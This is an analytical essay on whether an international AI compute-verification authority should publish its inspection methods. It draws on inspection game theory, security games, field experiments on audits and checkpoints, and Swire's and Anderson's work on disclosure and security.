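The compromise is for the authority to publish everything except the random draw of sites, days and chips to inspect, which is its nearest equivalent to a key. A state could learn, for example, that inspectors visit a quarter of all declared data centres each year and count 300 chips at each, but not whether its own site was next.

In the early 1960s, when governments were discussing how to inspect a ban on nuclear tests, mathematicians began to study whether such a state would still be tempted to cheat. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) traces this work from then to the treaties on nuclear, conventional and chemical weapons.

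### The inspection game

In the simplest version, a state has promised to obey a limit and is deciding whether to break it at one of its declared data centres. Obeying gains it nothing and costs it nothing. If it breaks the limit and escapes detection, it gains g. If the authority catches it, it loses p. The authority inspects the site with probability q, and an inspection catches a violation with probability d, so the chance of catching the state is q × d. On average, a violation is worth

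(1 − qd) × g − qd × p

to the state. This is zero or less when

qd ≥ g / (g + p).

Suppose a state would gain 1 from a secret training run and lose 4 if caught. The right-hand side is then 1/5, so the authority needs a 20% chance of catching the violation. At that chance, the state would gain 1 four times in five and lose 4 once in five, which averages to zero. If an inspection catches 80% of violations, the authority has to inspect a quarter of the sites (0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2).

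Suppose the authority publishes the method, violators adapt, and d falls to 0.4. The authority must then inspect half the sites to deter them. With 400 declared sites, that means 200 inspections a year instead of 100. The authority can weigh the extra inspections against what it gains by publishing, such as the confidence of member states. Publishing could also reduce the number of inspections needed. If outside reviewers found a flaw and the repair raised d to 0.9, 89 inspections a year would be enough.

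More inspections cannot always compensate for a lower d. If d falls below 0.2, the state gains on average by violating, even if inspectors visit every site. The relevant d is the informed detection rate, the probability that the method catches a violator who knows how it works. An authority that measured d on people who had never seen the manual would overestimate it and inspect too rarely. Publication lowers the detection rate of some methods much more than others, and it barely affects the random count of declared chips.

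A violation that lasts for several rounds of inspection is easier to catch. In an example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), an auditor checks 8 of a company's 20 controls each year and notices a fault in a control it checks 80% of the time. The chance of catching a given fault is 32% in one audit and about 69% over three. But the 69% figure assumes that a miss in one audit doesn't make a miss in the next more likely. If a violator has learned to hide its training run from a power sensor, the sensor will probably miss the run on the third visit for the same reason as on the first. Doubling the number of inspections makes up for a halved d only if the misses are independent.

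Random sampling within an inspection follows similar arithmetic, and a published rule can work very well. *SciCheck* (2026) describes a way to test whether someone carried out the training run they report. The person saves the model's state at intervals, dividing the run into segments, and the checker recomputes some segments chosen at random. If a share s of the segments is false and the checker draws k of them, the forger's chance of passing is at most (1 − s)<sup>k</sup>. With ten draws, that is 35% if a tenth of the run is false and 3% if three tenths are. In tests of these two cases, forgers passed 31–49% and 2–4% of the time, respectively. The figures above the limit came from unlucky draws that missed every false segment. With 29 draws, a forger who made up a tenth of the run would pass less than 5% of the time. Only the draw needs to be secret, so that the forger cannot predict which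 segments will be checked.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) applies sampling to the chips themselves. Each chip would log fingerprints of the model it was training, and an incriminating fingerprint on a single chip would be enough to prove a violation. Inspectors would need to sample a roughly fixed fraction of a state's chips in each period. The fraction is smaller for larger training runs, which leave traces on more chips.

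### Why announcing can beat silence

An authority that needs to inspect a quarter of its sites could do so without telling anyone, but it would find that rate hard to sustain. If every state complies, inspectors find nothing and their work looks like a waste of money, so the authority cuts inspections back. Violations then become profitable again.

The standard solution, when neither side commits itself in advance, is for both to act at random. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) models a case where an inspection always detects a crime. The inspector pays k for each inspection and earns r for each crime it finds, so inspecting is worthwhile only if the share of people committing crimes is at least k/r. If an inspection costs 1 and a discovery is worth 10, that share settles at 10%. A heavier penalty for criminals doesn't change the crime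 rate, because the penalty isn't in the formula, but it does lead inspectors to inspect less. Inspections and violations also both persist in the model in *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013), where an inspection can miss a violation.

Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, pointed out that the inspector can announce its inspection probabilities and commit to them before the inspected party acts. This is called inspector leadership. The inspected party cannot openly threaten to violate the agreement, because it has already promised to comply. In the example with 400 sites, the authority would announce that it inspects 26% of sites a year, slightly more than the 25% at which a state would be indifferent. Every state that works out its expected gain would then comply. The authority would carry out about as many inspections as before,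 but would no longer have to tolerate violations. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, consider leadership a natural fit for inspection problems.

von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, studied an inspector who has a limited number of inspections to spread over a longer period. Take two months and one inspection. A successful violation is worth 1 to the violator and costs the authority 1. A violation that inspectors catch costs the violator 1 and the authority 0.5, because even a discovered violation means that the agreement has failed. By von Stengel's formulas, the authority should inspect in the first month with a probability of one third, and otherwise save the inspection for the second.

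If the authority has a one-third chance of inspecting in the first month but cannot commit to those odds, the violator breaks the limit that month two times out of three, and the authority loses about 0.67 on average. If it announces the same odds and sticks to them, the violator breaks the limit only after the inspection has been used, and the authority's average loss falls to about 0.33. The violator does equally well either way, so the authority's gain comes entirely from preventing violations that inspectors would otherwise have caught.

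This example also shows a weakness of fixed quotas. The inspected state can count visits, and once the authority has used its last inspection of the year, the state can cheat without risk of inspection until the next year. New START, the 2010 nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed each side 18 inspections a year. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could fix the overall frequency of inspections and use a public randomising device to decide each case. If every site had an independent chance of inspection each week, its owner could not use a visit on Monday to predict whether inspectors would come the following week.

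Leadership also depends on states believing the announced inspection rate. If every state complies when the authority announces a rate of 26%, the authority can save money by quietly inspecting only 10%. The inspector in von Stengel's work therefore uses a "roulette wheel" whose odds the other side can verify, and an AI authority would need some way to prove that its draws were random. It could also fix its inspection budget in the treaty, so that it could not spend the money on anything else.

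Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, extended the idea to an inspector who announces in advance which readings will raise an alarm. The risk of a false alarm makes compliance less attractive, because a state may suffer for a violation it did not commit. If a complying state in the earlier example faced a 10% chance of a false alarm with a penalty of 1, the authority would need a 22% chance of catching a violation, up from 20%. Avenhaus and Okada report that several international safeguards systems already disclose the procedure to the inspected party. Inspected parties obey the rules in the vast majority of cases, according to *Inspector Leadership* (1996), a chapter in a textbook on verifying data.

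### When nobody knows whether the violator is watching

Airport police and air marshals have used a similar approach. At Los Angeles International Airport, a program called ARMOR helped police place road checkpoints and dog patrols at random, and the US Federal Air Marshals used another, IRIS, to decide which flights to guard. Both are based on a Stackelberg security game, in which the defender first commits to a probability of guarding each target. The attacker then chooses a target, knowing those probabilities but not where the guards are that day.

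An attacker may not study the schedule, though, and the best schedule against an attacker who has studied it may not be the best against one who hasn't. In *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014) found that the best announced schedule is also a best choice against an attacker who has not seen it, provided that a patrol able to cover a group of targets could also cover any part of the group. Inspectors would usually meet this condition, since a team that can visit three data centres on one trip can also visit just one. The announced schedule remained a best choice even in most of the simulated games that did not meet the condition.

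The result fails much more often if the attacker can hit several targets at once, as Scher and Thiergart's violator does by splitting a training run across many sites. The authority would then need to know whether the violator had studied its inspection rates, because that would change which rates it should choose. Publishing the rates would at least remove this uncertainty, since the authority could plan for a violator who knows them.

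### When it pays to hide more

Other models support hiding more than the draw. *Comparing Strategic Secrecy and Stackelberg Commitment in Security Games* (Guo, An and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a police station that protects three districts and is equally likely to have one patrol unit or two on any given day. If the attacked district is unguarded, the attacker gains 12 in either of the two rich districts or 2 in the poor one, and the police lose the same amount.

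On days with one unit, the police lose 6 on average whether or not they reveal how many units they have. On days with two units, they lose 1.5 if both are visible. But if the second unit is in plain clothes, the attacker sees one unit and cannot tell which kind of day it is. He attacks one of the rich districts, and the police, who are guarding both, lose nothing. The authority could similarly hide how many inspection teams it has, or how many sites have a second sensor.

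A small change reverses the result. If the police gain 8 from catching the attacker in the poor district, then on days when they have two units they do better to show both, because the visible patrols push him towards the poor district. The police now expect to gain 0.5 there, compared with nothing if they hide a unit. Guo and colleagues proved that secrecy is at least as good as commitment in zero-sum games, where whatever one side gains the other loses. Commitment does better the further a game is from zero-sum.

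An AI agreement is probably not zero-sum, because the authority and the violator would both rather avoid a public violation, which could bring down an agreement that protects them both. That favours announcing inspection rates. But if a state thinks the model it is training in secret will decide a war, its gain would be almost exactly its rivals' loss, and the argument for plain-clothes inspectors would be stronger.

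Announcing part of the draw can also help. *Exploring Information Asymmetry in Two-Stage Security Games* (Xu, Rabinovich and colleagues, 2015) gives an example in which nine air marshals protect 20 flights, so each flight has a 45% chance of having a marshal. An attacker gains 1 on an unguarded flight and loses 1 on a guarded one, so he gains 0.1 on average and attacks. The defender loses 2 if the attacked flight is unguarded and gains 1 if it is guarded, an average loss of 0.65.

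Now suppose the captain always announces a marshal when one is on board, and also announces one on about 82% of the flights without one. The attacker knows this policy. When he hears the announcement, the chance that a marshal is there is exactly one half, so he has nothing to gain by attacking and doesn't attack. He attacks only on the 10% of flights where the captain stays silent, and the defender's average loss falls to 0.2.

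An AI authority could do this without false announcements. Suppose it could carry out only 60 inspections a year for its 400 sites. If it spread them evenly, each site would have a 15% chance of being inspected. With d = 0.8, the chance of catching a violation would be 12%, too low to deter anyone in the earlier example. But if the authority drew 240 sites at random and told their owners that it would inspect a quarter of those sites, it would deter violations at all 240. The owners of the other 160 would know that their sites would not be inspected. This works only if violators cannot react in time. Xu and colleagues assume that the attacker has already boarded the plane when he hears the announcement. A violator with a month's warning could move its training run from a listed site to an unlisted one.

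Partial disclosure of this kind does not help in zero-sum games. *Information Disclosure as a Means to Security* (Rabinovich, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) reaches the same conclusion using the example of a ranger who guards rhinos from poachers and gives public interviews. She knows where the rhinos are grazing and the poacher does not. She can deter him with carefully vague hints about how often her guard post matches their location, but only because he also loses if he tries and finds no rhinos. If the game were zero-sum, she would do best to say nothing.

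### Short-notice inspections

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, already works partly this way. Under the model agreement from the early 1970s that most of its inspections rest on, the agency can carry out some routine inspections without notice, choosing them by random sampling. Where practicable, the agency is also meant to tell each state the general periods in which it expects to inspect, so the state knows roughly how often inspectors will come but not on which days.

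At plants that make nuclear fuel, the IAEA has combined such visits with an electronic "mailbox". The operator enters the details of its material before it knows whether inspectors are coming. If they arrive at short notice, they can compare the material with a record that the operator can no longer change. The record has to come first, as in *SciCheck*, where a forger has to commit to a record of the training run before the checker draws the segments. A data centre could likewise send the authority a sealed log every day.

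Several proposals would apply this practice to AI. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) recommends inspections, often at short notice, with random timing and a random sample of chips, to stop owners from covering up violations. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would limit inspectors to the largest data centres and have them check randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering with the remote monitoring. This is partly to protect trade secrets, since a short visit to a few racks reveals less than a full tour. The paper also warns that inspections are politically difficult, and that Soviet objections to them held up arms control during the Cold War.

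*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) points to another precedent, the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets a member request a surprise "challenge inspection" of a state that it suspects of cheating. No state requested one in the treaty's first 25 years. A request amounts to a public accusation, and the accuser may have to reveal why it is suspicious. Inspecting sites chosen by random draw accuses nobody and does not reveal any intelligence source.

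Hiding the draw is hard because inspectors have to travel. An inspector who needs a visa, or who must take one of two weekly flights, reveals the visit in advance. People inside the authority can leak the draw too. Between 2015 and 2017, staff at the accounting firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the firm's audits that an American regulator planned to inspect. The lists came from current and former employees of the regulator, and KPMG reviewed some of those audits before the inspectors arrived. It paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. The leak spoiled some of the inspections, but the regulator's methods had not failed, and it could choose other audits in later years. An authority could limit the damage from leaks by making each draw as late as possible, so that few people know the result for more than a few hours.

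### Announced enforcement in the field

Experiments on taxpayers, drivers and factories give some idea of whether people respond as the models predict. In a Danish study of more than 40,000 taxpayers, published in 2011, Henrik Kleven and fellow economists worked with the tax authority to send warning letters to randomly chosen people. Some letters said an audit was certain, and others said the chance was one half. The second kind almost exactly matches the middle position, because the authority announced the probability but kept the draw secret. Both kinds of letter raised the income that people reported, and the certain audit had the larger effect. The letters had no effect on income that employers and banks had already reported to the authority, where there was little cheating to deter.

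In an earlier experiment, in 1995, Minnesota wrote to 1,724 randomly chosen taxpayers to say it would "closely examine" their next returns. Those with low and middle incomes then paid more tax than a comparison group, mainly if they had business or farm income that was easy to hide. But the tax that high earners reported fell sharply compared with that of similar people who received no letter. The researchers suggested that rich taxpayers with professional advisers might treat an audit as the start of a negotiation. Countries with large legal and intelligence staffs may resemble the high earners more than the other taxpayers.

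Marcelo Bérgolo and fellow economists tested whether people weigh the chance of being caught against the penalty. They worked with Uruguay's tax authority to send letters to 20,440 small and medium-sized firms. Some of the letters gave figures for the chance of an audit and the size of the penalty. Letters that mentioned audits reduced evasion, but the firms did not respond to the figures as the theory predicts. The researchers compared audits to scarecrows, which work by fear. Firms had also greatly overestimated the chance of an audit. This is a problem for the middle position, because publishing a true but low inspection rate may reassure people who had feared a higher one.

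In Rajasthan, India, the economists Abhijit Banerjee and Esther Duflo and their colleagues studied police checkpoints for drunk drivers. Some police stations kept the checkpoint at the best location, and others rotated it among three. Rotating checkpoints reduced night-time accidents by 17% and deaths by 25%, while fixed ones had no significant effect. Drivers can learn where a fixed checkpoint is and go around it. The experiment supports hiding the location, but it did not test whether announcing a rate helps, because the police never announced how often they would be on a given road.

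Random selection can also make inspections less effective. Duflo and other colleagues worked with an Indian environmental regulator to double the inspection rate at some polluting factories, assigning the extra inspections at random. The factories improved only slightly. The regulator's staff were good at guessing which factories were the worst, and the researchers estimated that inspections chosen by the staff cut pollution about three times as much as the same number of random ones.

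An authority could keep some of this advantage by weighting the draw, for example by giving suspicious sites a 60% chance of inspection and others 10%. But publishing the weights would show violators which sites the authority considered harmless. It could instead publish only the lowest rate that applies to any site and keep the extra weights secret, much as American law lets the Internal Revenue Service keep secret its standards for choosing which returns to audit. Unless the lowest rate were enough to deter violations by itself, the authority would be relying on violators not knowing the weights.

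### What the calculation takes for granted

The model assumes violators weigh the odds correctly. The Uruguayan firms did not, and they were deciding about money, which is easy to count. A head of state whose advisers insist inspectors will never find the site may act as though d were zero, whatever the authority has published. A frightened government may also cheat despite bad odds because it thinks a rival is already cheating.

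Deterrence also requires a real penalty. If p were 0.5 instead of 4, the authority would need a 67% chance of catching a violation. If d were 0.8, it would have to inspect 83% of sites, and if d were 0.4, no inspection rate would be enough. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification and enforcement proposals, leaves open what should follow a detected violation and what would make the response a deterrent. Other governments might hesitate to impose sanctions on the United States or China, whose violations would be the most damaging. An ally of the accused could also refuse to act on evidence that it was not allowed to examine.

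Nobody knows the gain, g, either. If a lead in AI were worth 10 to a state and the penalty stayed at 4, the authority would need a 71% chance of detection. With d = 0.8, it would have to inspect 89% of sites. If publication halved d, even inspecting every site would not deter the state. The gain could also differ between states, or grow as models improve. As a precaution, the authority could set inspection rates high enough for the worst case, but states have to accept the inspections.

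*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) quantifies this conflict. In its model, a state that secretly pushes ahead needs about 12 months to secure its advantage. A chance of about 32% of catching it in that time is enough to make cheating not worthwhile, which means roughly one discovery every 31 months. But a state that cheats anyway still succeeds 68% of the time. Cutting that to 10% would take about six times the rate of discovery. The authority might well want this higher rate where a single violation could not be undone, because deterrence does not protect against a state that misjudges the odds.

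The inspection rate also has an upper limit in this model, because inspections burden honest states and too many would make the agreement not worth joining. A voluntary agreement is possible only if the rate needed for deterrence is below that limit. If publishing its methods forced an authority to double its inspections, it might still be able to deter its members, but fewer states might be willing to join.

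## When disclosure helps the violator more than the authority

If publishing a method halved its detection rate, the authority would need twice as many inspections. The inspection game cannot show which methods would lose that much. Peter Swire, an American law professor and formerly the Clinton administration's chief counsellor for privacy, worked on a more general form of this problem in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004). Programmers like to say that there is no security through obscurity, while a wartime slogan warned that loose lips sink ships. Swire tried to work out when each slogan is right.

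He asked how much any disclosure would help attackers, by pointing out a weakness they would otherwise have missed, and how much it would help defenders, by showing them how to repair the weakness or warning more of them about it. If each answer is either "a little" or "a lot", there are four cases.

- In the open source case, disclosure helps defenders a lot and attackers a little. The program that draws the authority's random serial numbers probably belongs here. Outside experts could find mistakes in it, and a violator who read it still could not predict the draw.
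- In the military case, disclosure helps attackers a lot and defenders a little. A base gains nothing by publishing a map of its booby traps. For the authority, the equivalent might be a list of the signs by which its analysts recognise a disguised data centre.
- In the information sharing case, disclosure helps both a lot. Customs officers in many countries need to know which false papers chip smugglers are using, but so do the smugglers.
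- In the public domain case, disclosure helps neither much, because both sides already have the information. Most of what the authority could say about how satellites take photographs is of this sort.

### The pit and the camera

To explain what decides between these cases, Swire (2001) imagined defending his house with a pit covered by leaves in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, an early draft of the work. The pit's value depends on how well it works against the first trespasser, how many trespassers come, what each one learns, whether they tell each other, and how quickly the owner can dig a new pit elsewhere. A hidden pit works best against a first attack. If a trespasser survives and tells his friends where the pit is, an attack by one of them no longer counts as a first attack.

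The owner can undo this by moving the pits at random every night, so that yesterday's map is useless. Changing a password or randomly choosing new sites for each round of inspections has the same effect.

Computers usually lack the conditions that make a pit work. In 2001 Swire reported that attackers tried to get into the US military's computer systems more than 10,000 times a month. Suppose a company booby-traps eleven of the twelve ways to break into a program, so that trying any of the eleven freezes the program for good. A hacker with enough copies can keep trying until he finds the twelfth way, then post it online. An army attacking a walled city can't experiment so easily, and its soldiers may not live to report what they learned.

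Software makers also have to get repairs to millions of strangers. A general can tell his own officers about a weakness and order them to fix it, but a company cannot warn only its friendly customers. According to Cybersecurity Wiki, a guide hosted at Harvard, Swire concluded that disclosure helps defenders most when there are many of them and nobody can reach them privately or give them orders. For these reasons he expected disclosure to help more often in computer security than in physical security, though he thought there could be exceptions in both.

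He made an exception for surveillance, even on computers. A trespasser who jumps over a pit knows where it is, but one who walks past a hidden camera doesn't learn about it unless the owner publishes the picture. During the First World War, British codebreakers read a telegram in which Germany offered Mexico an alliance against the United States. Britain wanted the United States to know about the offer without Germany realising that its codes were broken, so it made the leak appear to come from inside the Mexican government. The telegram helped bring the United States into the war, and the British went on reading German messages.

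Most of the authority's methods watch violators without stopping them, so they resemble the camera more than the pit. But Swire also thought that a defender facing a determined, resourceful and competent enemy should assume the enemy knows every weakness the defender knows. The states that Scher and Thiergart worry about are enemies of this kind. By Swire's reasoning, the authority has reason to hide a method from such a state but should not rely on the state's ignorance of it.

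### Objections from people who break software

Swire posted his 2004 paper to Full Disclosure, a mailing list for people who find and publish software flaws, and asked for comments. Dave Aitel, of the security company Immunity, called it "academic fluff". In *New paper on Security and Obscurity* (2004), he objected to comparing computers with physical objects, because an owner notices a stolen chair but may never notice a stolen file. If Aitel is right, a world AI authority has the same problem, since a training run it fails to detect leaves nothing missing.

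Aitel's other main objection was about the word "attack", which can mean studying one's own copy of a program to find weaknesses or breaking into someone else's machine. In *Security & Obscurity* (2004), he pointed out that a researcher can reset his own copy as often as he likes, so traps that freeze the program don't hinder him. Swire replied that this supported his own emphasis on the number of attacks. He added that some software runs only on other people's machines, where an attacker may not have continuous access to it.

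A state might try only one forbidden training run in five years. But if it could build a copy of the authority's detector, it could test disguises on the copy thousands of times in private and make its one real attempt after finding a disguise that worked. Publishing the detector's design would make the copy easier to build. So even when violations are rare, there may be many attacks of the kind that make secrecy less effective over time.

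Adam Shostack, a security specialist, doubted that anyone could estimate how much attackers learn from each attempt. In *Swire on Disclosure*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, he warned that defenders who guess too low make bad decisions, such as assuming that attackers will need weeks to work something out. Swire agreed that the estimate was often hard to make, and named surveillance as the one clear area where the defender's whole aim is to keep its methods secret.

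Others thought he had misunderstood his opponents. CITP's *Security by Obscurity*, a post on a Princeton blog, argued that Kerckhoffs's principle allows secrets as long as people choose them carefully. A defender can calculate how long an enemy would take to guess a key, but not how long the enemy would take to discover a design. Armies sometimes rely on worse secrets, such as the route of a troopship, because they have no alternative. By this reasoning, the authority should rely on random draws at declared sites, where it has that option, but it might have to rely on worse secrets when it searches for undeclared sites.

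Fitzgerald (2004), writing on the same list, added that supporters of open software only ask for disclosure of things that people receive. Someone who has a locked box can eventually find out how it works, but nobody expects the army to publish plans for missiles it keeps to itself. A sensor inside a violator's data centre is like the locked box, whereas a satellite is like the missiles because the violator can never take it apart.

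### Anderson's symmetry argument

Swire expected the balance to vary with the situation. Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, had argued in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) that, under standard assumptions, openness helps attackers and defenders equally. He refined the argument in a later chapter, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent*.

The argument starts from research on software reliability. Testers tend to find the most obvious flaws early, and the remaining ones take longer and longer to find. After a long period of testing, the chance that the next test reveals a flaw is roughly

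E ≈ K / t

where t is the amount of testing so far and K depends on how good the software was at the start. Take K as 1 and suppose that the builders have tested for 10,000 hours and fixed everything they found. An attacker's chance of finding a new flaw in the next hour is then about 1 in 10,000. To halve it, the builders must double the testing.

Now suppose that everyone has to test without seeing the design, which makes flaws λ times harder to find. Anderson cites an estimate that λ is between 3 and 5 for mature software. If it is 4, the builders' 10,000 hours remove only as many flaws as 2,500 hours would have done with the design in view. An attacker who could see the design would have a chance of 1 in 2,500 each hour. But the attacker can't see it either and works four times more slowly, so the chance is 1 in 10,000 again:

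E ≈ K / (λ × t/λ) = K / t

The two λs cancel because secrecy hampers both sides equally. But a company's own engineers can read a design that it hides from everyone else. If they did all 10,000 hours of testing, and only the attacker lacked access to the design, his chance would fall to 1 in 40,000. Anderson thought this advantage would soon disappear for a large commercial product, because tens of thousands of customers without access would do far more testing than the engineers.

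A secret power sensor would have no such customers. By the same formula, the authority could keep its fourfold advantage until the design leaked, and then the violator's chance would rise back to 1 in 10,000. Publishing the design would be better than secrecy from the start only if outsiders added more than 30,000 hours of testing to the staff's 10,000. Popular software might attract that much testing, but a sensor probably would not unless the authority paid for it.

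Anderson's theoretical result that open and closed systems are equally secure requires that flaws are numerous and independent of each other, that people find them at random, and that builders fix them immediately. He thought the interesting question was what happens when these conditions fail, and several of them would probably fail for the authority.

Finding one flaw in a detection method may help people find others. For about 20 years, banks protected the PINs of cash cards with special processors that few people outside the payment industry had studied. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. Similarly, if one trick defeated a power sensor, related tricks might defeat every other sensor that measures power.

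Builders also take time to fix flaws. A study of IBM's mainframes found that the company fixed a flaw the eighth time someone reported it. Anderson's team once gave a manufacturer nine months to respond before publishing, and the manufacturer's departments spent all of it arguing about which of them was to blame. An international authority could easily be slower, because its member states might have to approve a new sensor.

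Having many rare flaws helps the attacker even when the repair process is perfect. Anderson imagined a program with a million flaws, each of which would take a tester a billion hours on average to find. An attacker needs only one flaw and will find one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who works for a million hours will find about 1,000 flaws, but has only a 0.1% chance of finding the one the attacker uses. Whether it is worthwhile to publish a detection method therefore depends partly on how many ways there are to fool it. If a state could disguise a training run from a sensor in a million ways, reviewers would hardly reduce the danger, but they might find all the ways if there were only five.

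### What happened when software flaws became public

Several researchers have measured how attackers and software companies respond to disclosure. They mostly studied the publication of particular flaws rather than whole designs, so the evidence bears only indirectly on the authority's choice.

Eric Rescorla examined databases of reported software flaws and found that searching for flaws reduced the number remaining very slowly, if at all. He suggested in 2004 that publishing and fixing flaws might do more harm than good, because the fixes barely improve the software while people who have not installed them become easy targets. The economists Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu disagreed, arguing the same year for either faster disclosure or more liability for software companies.

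Later evidence was less discouraging about searching for flaws. Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter traced 140 flaws reported over seven and a half years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. About 62% of them had been there since the first version in the study. Reports of these old flaws became significantly rarer over time, which suggests that the software became safer. But people took more than two and a half years to report the first half of them, even though anyone could read the code.

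Disclosure also pushes companies to act. In a 2010 paper, Arora and three colleagues compared how quickly companies repaired flaws before and after the public learned of them. At any given moment, a company was almost two and a half times as likely to release a repair once a flaw was public. Open source developers were faster than companies that kept their code secret. An authority might need this pressure more than a software company does, since it has no competitors. Swire expected government agencies to keep too much secret for much the same reason. In *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, Shapiro and Siegel criticise officials for withholding anything that could help terrorists, a habit they blame for a harmful increase in secrecy.

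Attackers respond even more strongly. In 2012 Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş, researchers at the security company Symantec, searched records from 11 million computers for flaws that attackers had exploited before anyone disclosed them. They found 18, which attackers had exploited for an average of 312 days before disclosure. After disclosure, attacks rose by as much as 100,000 times.

The increase probably came mostly from people who could not have found the flaws themselves. Swire had already written that many attacks came from "script kiddies", who follow someone else's instructions and get stuck if a step fails. A world authority would have fewer such opponents, and its most dangerous ones would be more like the attackers who used the 18 flaws before disclosure. Secrecy about a flaw can also protect attackers, as it did during the 312 days. But publication could still give a smuggler or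 a small company a method of evasion that only a state would otherwise have had.

### Swire's factors and the authority

Nobody has measured any of Swire's factors for a world AI authority, so their values are guesses, some better founded than others.

There would probably be few serious violators, because few states or companies own enough chips for a large training run. They would be very capable, and each might make only one or two real attempts. They would also have little reason to tell each other what worked, since a state that had found a way to train a forbidden model would not want its rivals to copy it. These conditions favour secrecy, but smugglers might sell their techniques, and a violator with a copy of the detector could practise evading it as often as it liked.

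If a real attempt draws no response, the violator learns that its disguise worked, but not which part of it mattered. If the authority accuses the violator, the evidence may reveal what to avoid next time, as India may have learned from the American protest in 1995.

The authority learns much less, because it may never know that it has missed a training run. Anderson's formula assumes that each flaw is repaired once it causes a failure, but nobody will repair a flaw if the failure goes unnoticed. Even many real violations would therefore do little to improve the authority's methods. It would have to learn by paying people to stage violations, or from outsiders who studied its designs.

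It is easier to judge how quickly the authority could change a method, because it can rewrite software much faster than it can replace hardware in other countries' buildings.

### Two methods compared

Suppose the authority uses two methods. A program on its own computers searches the daily logs of declared data centres for signs of falsification. The authority also has sealed power sensors in 2,000 data centres. Both methods will be in use for ten years, and each has a flaw that the authority's staff have missed. Each method catches 80% of violators who don't know about its flaw and 40% of those who do.

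This example assumes that if the authority publishes a design, violators and outside reviewers find its flaw at once and the reviewers report it. The authority then repairs the program in a month but needs four years to replace the sensors. The example also assumes that if the authority keeps the design secret, a violator steals it after eight years and the authority never finds out. All these numbers are guesses, and the only safe assumption is that the program can be repaired faster than the sensors can be replaced.

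| | Log-checking program | Power sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Time to repair | 1 month | 48 months |
| Months exposed in ten years, if published | 1 | 48 |
| Months exposed in ten years, if secret | 24 | 24 |
| Average detection rate, if published | 80% | 64% |
| Average detection rate, if secret | 72% | 72% |

In this example, the authority should publish the program and hide the sensors. The program fits Swire's open source case. The sensors are closer to his military case, because publishing their design would help violators immediately and the authority only after four years.

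If the authority keeps the logs, it can also run the repaired program on them to look for violations that the flawed version missed. Replacing a sensor doesn't allow this, because the new sensor can't measure past events that the old one didn't record.

But the case for publishing the program depends on reviewers noticing the flaw. If violators found it and no reviewer did, the program would be exposed for all 120 months. With the other guesses unchanged, publishing beats secrecy only if there is at least an 81% chance that a reviewer reports the flaw. An authority that published its code but did nothing to attract reviewers could easily fall short of that.

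The case for hiding the sensors is also weaker than the averages suggest. A violator that knew about the flaw would time its training for when the sensors were vulnerable, and both the four years after publication and the two years after the theft would probably be long enough. The authority would know about the first period, though. gadgeteer (2004), an anonymous member of the Full Disclosure list, made a similar point to Swire: an owner who can't repair a known weakness can still watch it more closely. The authority could double its inspections until the new sensors were in place, but it would have no reason to do so after a theft it had not noticed.

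The result for the sensors also depends heavily on the guess that their design would stay secret for eight years. If a violator obtained it after six years, the sensors would be exposed for 48 months whether or not the authority published the design. If a violator obtained it after three, the sensors would be exposed for 84 months under secrecy, and publishing would be better for them too.

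## How long a secret detection method stays secret

The case for hiding the power sensors depended on a guess about how long their design would stay secret. Past secrets can improve that guess slightly, but they are a biased sample because historians rarely hear about thefts of secrets that neither the thief nor the victim mentioned.

### Theft and insiders

In December 1976 the United States launched the first KH-11, a satellite that sent its pictures to the ground by radio. Earlier American photographic satellites dropped capsules of film, and Soviet forces reportedly did not realise that the new one took photographs and left some equipment uncovered when it passed over. William Kampiles, a junior CIA employee, resigned in November 1977 and took a copy of the satellite's technical manual with him. Early in 1978 he sold it to a Soviet officer in Athens for $3,000. The manual described what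 the satellite could and could not do, and had stayed secret for little more than a year after the launch.

The CIA found out because Kampiles told a former colleague about his Soviet contacts, apparently hoping the agency would take him back as a double agent. At his trial, which ended in a 40-year sentence, the CIA admitted that more than a dozen other copies were missing. The United States kept building satellites of this type for decades. Their pictures were still useful after the sale, but Soviet forces knew when to hide things from the satellites.

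An authority could roughly estimate the risk from its own insiders. If 500 people know the design of the power sensors, and each has a 1 in 5,000 chance per year of passing it to a violator, the chance of a leak is about 10% a year. If the authority never notices the leak, violators can exploit the sensors for an average of 44 months out of the ten years, compared with 48 months if the authority publishes the design at the start. With 2,000 insiders, the average under secrecy rises to 91 months.

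The result depends mostly on the figure of 1 in 5,000, and nobody knows the true figure. In 2016 the physicist David Robert Grimes estimated it at about 4 in a million from exposed secrets, including the mass surveillance that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013, using assumptions that favour secrecy. With 2,000 insiders, violators would then have only about 5 months on average. But Grimes counted the NSA's whole staff as insiders, although many cannot have known about the programme. He also counted only leaks to the public. Kampiles sold his manual in private, and the CIA might never have noticed if he had kept quiet.

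A world authority would have some reason to expect leaks to be more likely than Grimes's figure implies. Its staff would come from the states it watches, and an engineer might think it his duty to give a design to his own government.

### Taking the device apart

Opponents can discover a secret method without a leak if they own a device that contains it. In 1987 engineers working on GSM, the European standard for digital mobile phones, designed a secret cipher called A5/1 to protect calls. An outline leaked in 1994, and in 1999 the researcher Marc Briceno worked out the full design from an ordinary phone. Cryptographers had published practical attacks by 2000. Many networks were still using the cipher more than ten years later, because replacing it meant changing equipment all over the world.

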